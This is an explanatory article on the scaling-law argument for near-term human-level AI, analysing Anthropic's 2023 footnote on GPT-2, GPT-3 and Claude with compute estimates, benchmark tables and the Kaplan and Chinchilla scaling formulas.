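# Extrapolating from GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude to human-level AI: the scaling-law argument for near-term AGI

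## The argument in Anthropic's footnote of March 2023

The scaling-law argument for near-term AGI is a forecast of AI progress based on the amount of computation companies use to train language models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks; "human-level AI" means the same here. The argument is that each large increase in computation has so far come with a large gain in what the models can do, another large increase is coming, and the gain that comes with it may be enough to reach human level. The AI company Anthropic explained why it expected rapid progress in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay published on 8 March 2023. The essay's third footnote gives a short version of the argument. It compares three language models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude, and extrapolates from them to models that take a thousand times more computation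 to train.

### The three models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

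OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Without task-specific training, it could write a page of coherent prose and do rudimentary translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. It also repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. On topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable.

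*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Its main finding was that the larger model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Human judges had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The model still did poorly on some tests, including one on judging whether one statement follows from another.

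Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. It launched Claude generally on 14 March 2023 with *Introducing Claude* (2023), after some months of closed testing with companies such as Notion and Quora. Unlike GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, which continued a text, Claude was an assistant that answered requests. Turning a pretrained model into an assistant takes further training, which researchers call post-training.

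### Compute and loss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates it at about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

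Numbers of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A tenfold increase is one OOM and a thousandfold increase is three. In general, the number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs.

Loss measures the error in a model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. Researchers compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then averaging these values. The unit is the nat. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The part that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data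 or training compute grows.

### Earlier work at OpenAI

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI on both the growth of compute and its link to performance. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleague Danny Hernandez analysed that growth in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* summarised in May 2018. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute behind well-known AI results since 2012 and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. They tracked compute because it is far easier to measure than new algorithms or data, and aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. They thought the trend could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends alone cannot show how long it will last.

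Kaplan and colleagues studied the link to performance by training models of many sizes. They found that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew, with some curves spanning more than seven OOMs. The curves were power laws, so multiplying compute by a given factor lowers the loss by the same proportion wherever one starts, which is why it makes sense to compare jumps in OOMs. GPT-3 then extended the range by two more OOMs, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the curve. Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei co-wrote both papers, and all four went on to found Anthropic with others in 2021.

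In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said the scaling laws showed that one could make AIs "smarter in a predictable way". Kaplan and colleagues had made a narrower claim, about loss, in the scaling-law paper. They listed as an open question whether continued improvement in loss would also improve performance on language tasks. Brown and colleagues did report gains across a broad range of tasks, but only up to the size of GPT-3.

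Anthropic recalled that in 2019 its founders saw five possible "walls" that might slow or stop AI progress: multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text), logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer of learning from one task to another, and long-term memory. By March 2023 it considered several of them to have fallen, and gave multimodality and logical reasoning as examples, without stating the status of the other three. Anthropic wrote that most of its staff had therefore become more convinced that rapid progress would continue.

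Others had reasoned this way before Anthropic. An earlier blog post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out and disputed "the enthusiast's argument" for GPT models leading to AGI, and noted that the online writers gwern and bmk, among others, had made roughly the same case. The argument's first premise was that loss would keep falling with more compute and data, without new conceptual advances. Anthropic's footnote added compute figures and a probability to this kind of reasoning.

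### The footnote, step by step

Anthropic attached the footnote to a remark that training an AI system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so it thought there was plenty of room to spend more. In the footnote, Anthropic estimates what the extra spending might achieve.

Compute rose about 250x from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and Anthropic attributes most of the improvement between them to that increase. It guesses that another 50x separates the original GPT-3 from the state-of-the-art models of 2023. Based on trends in cost and spending, it expects the compute used for the largest models to grow by around 1000x over the following five years. "If the scaling laws hold", this would produce a capability jump (the difference in what two successive models can do) significantly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or the one from GPT-3 to Claude. Anthropic writes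 that, based on its experience with these systems, such a jump "feels to many of us like it could result in human-level performance" on most tasks.

Anthropic names four facts under this reasoning and keeps them apart from the judgement at the end. The whole argument then has five steps:

1. **Compute difference.** The later model took a known or estimated multiple of the earlier model's training compute.
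2. **Performance difference.** The later model was better by an amount that tests and users can judge.
3. **Scaling laws.** The relation between compute and performance continues, so one can project it to future systems.
4. **Cost and spending.** Cheaper computation and larger budgets will make the next increase in compute about a thousandfold.
5. **Intuition.** An improvement of the projected size would bring a model to human level on most tasks.

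Anthropic describes the four facts as "available to anyone". That is fair for GPT-2 and GPT-3, since OpenAI had published their sizes and test scores. It is much less fair for Claude, because Anthropic gives no figure for Claude's training compute and published the essay six days before the model's general launch, when it had only begun to deploy it. The 50x figure refers to the best models of 2023 in general, and almost ten months of the year remained when the essay appeared. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot* (2023) that GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, came out on the same day as Claude. Some other researchers' estimates of the two earlier multiples differ from Anthropic's.

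The argument has to rely on intuition to identify human level, because a scaling law predicts a future model's loss but not the loss at which a model would do most tasks as well as a person. Someone could accept every figure in the footnote and still think that a model three orders of magnitude beyond Claude would fall well short of people, or far surpass them. Anthropic calls its intuition "informed" and the method "imperfect".

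### The sizes of the three jumps

Converted to OOMs, the footnote's figures look like this:

| Jump | Multiple of compute | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 250x | 2.4 | Anthropic's estimate |
| GPT-3 to the best models of 2023 | about 50x | 1.7 | Anthropic's guess |
| Best models of 2023 to the largest models five years later | about 1000x | 3.0 | Projection from cost and spending |

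The projected 1000x increase in compute is four times the 250x increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and twenty times the 50x increase from GPT-3 to Claude. In orders of magnitude, the more suitable scale for power laws, it is 1.25 times the first increase and 1.8 times the second. "Significantly larger" is therefore a fair description when the projected jump is compared with the one from GPT-3 to Claude, but a generous one when it is compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

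The two earlier jumps, from GPT-2 to the models of 2023, together come to a factor of 12,500, or 4.1 OOMs. The projected jump is about three quarters as large, measured in OOMs. To test the intuition, a reader can picture an advance on Claude somewhat greater than GPT-3's advance on GPT-2, but smaller than the whole advance from GPT-2 to Claude.

Applied to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the multiples put the best models of 2023 near 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest models of 2028 near 1.6 × 10²⁸. A thousandfold increase in five years means growth of about 4x a year, or a doubling every six months. This is slower than the tenfold annual growth that Amodei and Hernandez had found, which would have given 100,000x over the same period. It is faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which would give less than 6x in five years.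 Anthropic does not show how it arrived at its rate.

### How much Anthropic claimed

The footnote contains two forecasts with different dates. Anthropic expects the thousandfold increase in compute within five years, by 2028, and believes the resulting jump "could" reach human-level performance across most tasks, but it gives no probability for that outcome. It judges that the four facts support a greater than 10% likelihood of "broadly human-level AI systems" within the next decade, by 2033. The footnote includes no test for human-level performance in either forecast. Anthropic thus did not predict human-level AI by 2028, and its absence then would weaken the ten-year estimate but not refute it.

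"Greater than 10%" is also only a lower bound, so someone who believes 15% and someone who believes 80% can both accept it. Anthropic wanted companies, governments and civil society to prepare for an event it compared to the industrial revolution, and a one-in-ten chance of that is reason enough. Anthropic goes further in the main text, describing a broader picture in which rapid progress continues and most or all knowledge work may become automatable in the not-too-distant future. It reports that its staff tend to think this "more likely than not", but adds that the picture may be "completely wrongheaded" and that work on AI development may have biased them.

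Anthropic also admits that the compute figures are best estimates without supporting details, and that the analysis ignores algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training. In another footnote to the same essay, it describes algorithmic progress as apparently exponential and faster than Moore's law, and writes that a forecast should multiply it by the growth in spending and hardware. A projection from compute alone is therefore too low, because future models will also benefit from better methods. But better methods may also have produced part of the improvement from GPT-3 to Claude. In that case, the comparison overstates what the 50x increase in compute achieved and what a further thousandfold increase would achieve by itself.

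In December 2023 Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the US Senate a shorter version of the case. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) repeated the tenfold annual trend, the scaling laws and the comparison with Hubble and the Large Hadron Collider, but left out the three multiples and the 10%. It also omitted the footnote's most useful admission, which was about where Anthropic's staff disagreed. According to Anthropic, they differed little over the compute figures or the trends, and the "vast majority" of their disagreement was about how large a jump in capability to expect from the next jump in compute.

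## How large the earlier jumps were, in compute and in test results

Anthropic's footnote compares GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude, but outsiders can calculate the training compute from published figures only for GPT-3. For GPT-2, they have to guess how long OpenAI trained it, and for Claude, they have only Anthropic's guess about the best models of 2023. Test scores are easier to find, at least for GPT-2 and GPT-3, though they depend a lot on the choice of test and how the testers pose the questions.

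### GPT-3's compute

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token can be written C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. For GPT-3, the rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10²³ using the exact size of 174.6 billion parameters.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically uses less than 10% of the total compute. The rule also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. In T5, a Google model with separate parts for reading and writing text, only half are, so Brown and colleagues used a factor of 3 instead of 6.

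D includes repeated passes over the same text. GPT-3, for example, went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but through less than half of its largest source, a filtered copy of the web archive Common Crawl. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the data term as the number of training examples times the number of epochs, or full passes through the training data.

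Gwern notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's total training compute was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. AlphaGo Zero could play Go but not write, so compute is a guide to ability only when comparing systems of the same kind.

### GPT-2's compute

OpenAI published GPT-2's parameter count and the size of its training text, but not the number of epochs. A table in the GPT-3 paper lists training compute for 17 models, including several from other companies, but omits GPT-2.

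One can work backwards from Anthropic's 250x. Dividing GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by 250 gives 1.26 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. With 1.5 billion parameters, that corresponds to 140 billion tokens. GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI called WebText, came to 40 gigabytes. At the common rate of about four bytes per token this is 10 billion tokens, so Anthropic's figure implies about 14 epochs. (Public guesses at the size of WebText run from 3 billion to 15 billion tokens, so the number of epochs is uncertain too.)

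A longer training run for GPT-2 would make the compute ratio between it and GPT-3 smaller. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) used data from someone else's report to calculate that OpenAI had trained for about 42 epochs, though he warned that the numbers were "shaky". If his figure holds for the largest GPT-2, the model processed about 420 billion tokens, more than GPT-3 did.

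| Assumption about GPT-2 | Tokens processed | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's multiple | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 250x is right | 140 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 250x | 2.4 |
| Same number of tokens as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 117x | 2.1 |
| 42 epochs of 10 billion tokens | 420 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 83x | 1.9 |

The middle row is the ratio of the two models' sizes. Anthropic's figure of 250x is right only if GPT-3 processed a little over twice as many tokens as GPT-2. That is possible, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and may have known the true number. Without inside information, any figure between about 80x and 250x is defensible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a rule of thumb that OpenAI raised training compute by around 100x with each whole-numbered GPT until GPT-5, which is towards the lower end of that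 range.

### The best models of 2023, and Claude

The same rule of thumb puts GPT-4 at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the 1.6 × 10²⁵ that follows from Anthropic's guess of 50x. Both numbers are guesses, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Such gaps are common enough that Epoch AI's documentation for its database of AI models includes a page, *Estimation*, on how staff estimate compute when developers do not report it directly. A factor of two is only 0.3 OOMs, so the two guesses agree fairly well.

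Claude's jump in compute is harder to establish. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022, about a year before the essay, and wrote in the essay that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and "the public state of the art" had become smaller. The footnote's 50x describes the state of the art in 2023, so using it for the jump from GPT-3 to Claude pairs the compute of one group of models with the abilities of another. If Claude took less than 50 times GPT-3's compute, each OOM added more ability than the footnote implies and the extrapolation underestimates future ability, whereas it overestimates future ability if Claude took more.

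The evidence about ability in this second jump is no firmer than the evidence about compute, and the first jump is much better documented. Anthropic gives no test scores for Claude in its essay. It says that AI systems were nearing human level on many tasks and that its staff knew the models well. Part of what the staff had seen also came from the post-training that made Claude an assistant, which the original GPT-3 had not had.

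### Scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The table below compares GPT-2 and GPT-3 on four tests, using scores from Brown and colleagues' paper. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, so lower is better. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of one in three for the correct word. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Neither model had any training specific to these tests.

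| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples in prompt | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage (perplexity) | 8.63 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 1.92 |
| Penn Tree Bank: predicting ordinary text (perplexity) | 35.8 | 20.5 | – | – |
| CoQA: questions about a text, in conversation (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions from memory (% correct) | 4 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

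GPT-3 made large gains over GPT-2. On LAMBADA, the typical probability assigned to the right word rose from about 12% to 33% without examples and to 52% with them. On CoQA, GPT-3 came within three points of the human score. On Natural Questions, it did several times better than GPT-2 but still got most of the questions wrong.

Testers could correctly report quite different gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3, depending on the prompt. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. A few examples in a fill-in-the-blank format make the task clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4%, though a single example lowered it to 72.5%. On Natural Questions, examples doubled GPT-3's score.

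Some test questions had also leaked into GPT-3's training text. OpenAI tried to filter them out, but a bug left some in, and the company judged retraining too expensive. About 43% of the LAMBADA passages overlapped with the training data. When Brown and colleagues rescored the model on the remaining passages, its score changed by less than half a point, so memorisation probably explains little of the gain.

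Loss should be the cleanest measure of the jump, but it too is easy to get wrong. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the two figures are in different units. The first is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, which gives bits, while the second comes from a scaling formula that gives nats. GPT-2's loss in nats would be about 2.3, so the fall to 1.73 is about a quarter. Even this is rough, because the two figures refer to different test texts and Gwern read GPT-2's off a chart.

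### One recipe, two sizes

GPT-3 used more compute than GPT-2, but its training text was also larger and more varied and, unlike GPT-2's, deliberately included languages other than English. Its better translation therefore cannot be due to scale alone. A comparison within the GPT-3 paper avoids this problem because Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text for the same 300 billion tokens.

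One of the eight GPT-3 models has 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Training it took 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-2. Training the full GPT-3 took 132 times as much compute (2.1 OOMs). The two models therefore give a fair approximation of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with the data held fixed. On Natural Questions, the small model scored 4.4% without examples, almost the same as GPT-2's 4%, though the prompts may have differed.

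All the scores in the next table are for prompts with several examples.

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 4.5% | 100% | 95.5 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 4.2% | 67.2% | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA: trivia questions from memory | 32.1% | 71.2% | 39.1 |
| LAMBADA | 57.0% | 86.4% | 29.4 |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 40.6% | 65.2% | 24.6 |
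| HellaSwag: choosing the best ending to a story | 54.9% | 79.3% | 24.4 |
| QuAC: questions in a dialogue (F1) | 34.2 | 44.3 | 10.1 |
| PIQA: common sense about physical objects | 74.3% | 82.3% | 8.0 |
| ANLI, round 1: does one statement follow from another? | 32.5% | 36.8% | 4.3 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

The larger model beat the average college applicant on the SAT analogies, where applicants scored 57%. On ANLI it scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and neither model could spell a word backwards. On a test not in the table, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, after the researchers had tried several phrasings of the question.

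People also found it harder to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones than a smaller model's. Brown and colleagues gave about 80 participants per model short news articles, some real and some machine-written, and asked which were which. Participants were right 62% of the time with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 52% with GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that compute explains most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, since a change of size alone reproduces large gains on many tasks. It is weaker evidence about how much each OOM improves results. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that training the smaller models on 300 billion tokens was inefficient. By the scaling laws of 2020, a larger model trained on less text would have performed better for the same 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table therefore compares GPT-3 with a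 model worse than the best available for that compute, and somewhat overstates the gain from the extra compute.

The prompt also matters more for large models than for small ones. Without examples in the prompt, going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters raised LAMBADA accuracy by 12.6 points, from 63.6% to 76.2%. With examples, the gain was 29.4 points, because the examples lowered the small model's accuracy and raised the large one's. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described this ability to pick up a task from the prompt as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. Anyone who considers this ability the real novelty will judge the jump to be much larger than someone who looks only at scores without examples.

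### How people received GPT-3

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post. According to Gwern, researchers showed remarkably little interest and much of the public discussion was dismissive. The model drew wider notice only after OpenAI gave some outsiders access to it.

Some readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. The model's design was almost unchanged from GPT-2, and on many standard tests it lost to smaller models trained further for the task. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8 against a record of 89.0. On DROP, which requires simple reasoning about numbers in a text, it scored 36.5 against 89.1. Scaling also had serious sceptics at the time. Shortly before, a group led by Yonatan Bisk had noted that doubling the size of the largest models improved LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.5%, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders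 of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 points without examples in its prompt and by 18 with them.

Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction" (the next-token training described earlier) "is likely to hit limits" and that other methods would probably have to supplement it. They suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning and adding images. Amodei, Kaplan and others who later founded Anthropic co-wrote the paper, less than three years before the footnote.

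Gwern drew the opposite lesson from the same results. He had expected the returns to scale to be fading by 100 billion parameters and was surprised that they were not. He thought the standard tests had largely failed to capture the leap, since the scores on Penn Tree Bank and LAMBADA gave no reason to expect the jokes, poems and working programs that users got out of the model. By early 2021 this view had become more common. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

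The disagreement is relevant to the footnote. Informed people knew the compute and test scores for the same jump, yet some saw a modest advance and others a turning point. Anthropic's staff were judging from long use of the models, which may reveal things that tests miss, but others cannot check or quantify that impression.

### What two jumps can establish

The uncertainty about compute does not much change the forecast. If ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, then on Anthropic's figures the projected thousandfold increase is worth 1.25 jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If GPT-3 took only 83 times GPT-2's compute, the projected increase looks larger, at 1.56 such jumps. Measured against the jump from GPT-3 to the best models of 2023, it is worth 1.8 jumps if those models took 50 times GPT-3's compute, and 1.5 if they took 100 times.

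The method is weak when applied to ability. In Brown and colleagues' controlled comparison, 2.1 OOMs of compute raised the score on one task from near zero to perfect and left the score on another near zero. Because the gain varied so much by task, there is no obvious figure to multiply by 1.25 or 1.56. Scores on some tests also cannot rise by another jump, since a model that already adds two-digit numbers perfectly has no room to improve.

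The two jumps also can't show whether returns are steady, meaning whether an OOM of compute after GPT-3 improved models as much as an OOM before it. That would take a common measure of ability for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Claude, and the footnote doesn't give one. The record does support the claim that more compute, used on much the same design, made models better at most of the things researchers tested, though the gains varied enormously from task to task. Establishing a firmer relation would take many models trained in the same way at different sizes. Brown and colleagues trained eight such models, but the largest is GPT-3, which is about two OOMs short of the best models of 2023 and about five short of the models the footnote projects.

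## What scaling laws predict for a thousandfold increase in compute

When Anthropic wrote its footnote in March 2023, the two best-known scaling laws came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Both predict that loss keeps falling as compute grows, but they differ on how much further it can fall, and therefore on whether the next jump is larger or smaller than the earlier ones.

### The formulas of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues worked with transformers, the neural-network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. They fitted a power law for each thing that could hold a model back:

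- **Model size:** L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, for a model of N parameters with plenty of text and training time.
- **Data:** L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, for a large model with only D tokens of text.
- **Compute:** L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, for a compute budget C spent in the best way.

L is the loss in nats, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89.

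Kaplan and colleagues derived the compute law by tracking the loss of models of many sizes during training and finding the lowest loss any of them reached at each amount of compute. They then adjusted the result for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates, because they had used the same batch size for most runs and it was not always the most efficient.

Brown and colleagues repeated the fit for GPT-3, using their eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. They found L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, almost the same exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also lists an exponent of 0.048 for two later studies by other groups, from 2024 and 2025, which used different text.

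Neither formula has a term for irreducible loss, so both predict that the loss approaches zero, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, but their data showed no sign of levelling off, so they had little from which to estimate a floor. They did work out roughly where their formulas had to fail. They estimated that the best use of extra compute was to build much bigger models and add only a little text, with the number of tokens growing as C^0.26. With so little new text, the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The compute law therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

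Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their scaling laws would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten in compute. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute. By Anthropic's figures, the best models of 2023 used about 180,000 petaflop/s-days, 18 times the estimated limit, and the largest models of 2028 would use 18,000 times the limit. The 2020 laws alone therefore cannot support the footnote's projection.

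### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that avoids the contradiction:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. Researchers often call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that DeepMind built to test it.

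The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and text in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of different sizes on each and found the size at the bottom of each curve.
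3. They fitted the formula above to the final losses of all these runs.

All three approaches led to nearly the same recommendation, that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the advice on a large scale. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on almost every test. This was good evidence for the new split, but it was a single comparison at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, with no tests at intermediate sizes.

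### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during training, and a model reaches its best loss when the decline ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly every run. When they measured a model's loss after, say, 10 billion tokens, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to stop there. This distorts the comparison most at small compute budgets, where it makes small models with long training look best. As a result, the ideal model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

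Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million. The relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly, so a straight line fitted to small models mispredicts the best size at larger compute budgets.

A third difference is what counts as a parameter. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, because this gave cleaner curves. This hardly matters for GPT-2, where the table holds about 5% of the parameters. But one of their small models, with two layers of width 128, had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. Leaving out the table therefore exaggerates how fast models grow. From that small model to GPT-2, the parameter count grows about 3,750-fold without the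 table but only about 220-fold with it.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, more than the roughly 180 billion that Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives as optimal for its compute. The corrected Chinchilla law, described next, instead gives almost a trillion tokens and a smaller model, with 53 billion parameters.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from a figure in the original paper, where each dot's position gave the model's size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They set aside five runs with extremely little text per parameter and fitted the formula again:

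| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2085.4 | 0.3658 |

The paper contained two mistakes. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the program that searched for the best constants stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

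Two signs had suggested that the published fit was wrong. It implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods implied about 20, which is also roughly what Chinchilla was trained on. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The corrected fit agrees with 20 tokens per parameter, but for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more it is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

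### The three jumps, measured in loss

Both kinds of formula can be applied to the footnote's three steps of 250x, 50x and 1000x, starting from 1.26 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2. The GPT-3 fit only requires converting the compute to petaflop/s-days first.

Predicting loss from compute with the Chinchilla formula requires finding the best split between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). With C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Both terms then fall at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^−0.178 with the corrected constants. At GPT-2's compute, the best split is 3.1 billion parameters and 67 billion tokens. This gives a parameter term of 0.240 nats and a data term of 0.228, for a reducible loss of 0.469. Multiplying this by 250^−0.178 gives the reducible loss at 250 times the compute, and the other values are calculated the same way.

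| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, GPT-3 fit | Loss, corrected Chinchilla fit | Reducible part of the Chinchilla loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 2.29 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.73 | 1.99 | 0.175 |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.44 | 1.90 | 0.087 |
| Largest models of 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.03 | 1.84 | 0.025 |

The Chinchilla columns describe idealised models with the best split. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not have that split, but putting their actual sizes and token counts into the formula gives reducible losses of 0.48 and 0.19, again a drop of 0.29 nats. GPT-3's poor split wasted surprisingly little compute. By the corrected formula, an ideal model would have needed about 60% as much to reach the same loss.

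| Step | Drop, GPT-3 fit | As a share of the loss | Drop, Chinchilla fit | As a share of the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250x (GPT-2 to GPT-3) | 0.53 | 23% | 0.29 | 63% |
| 50x (GPT-3 to best of 2023) | 0.30 | 17% | 0.09 | 50% |
| 1000x (best of 2023 to 2028) | 0.41 | 28% | 0.06 | 71% |

Anthropic expected the next capability jump to be "significantly larger" than either of the earlier ones. Under both formulas, the thousandfold step does produce the largest proportional fall in loss. But a power law always turns a bigger multiple of compute into a bigger proportional fall, so this ranking follows from the sizes of the multiples alone (1000, 250 and 50).

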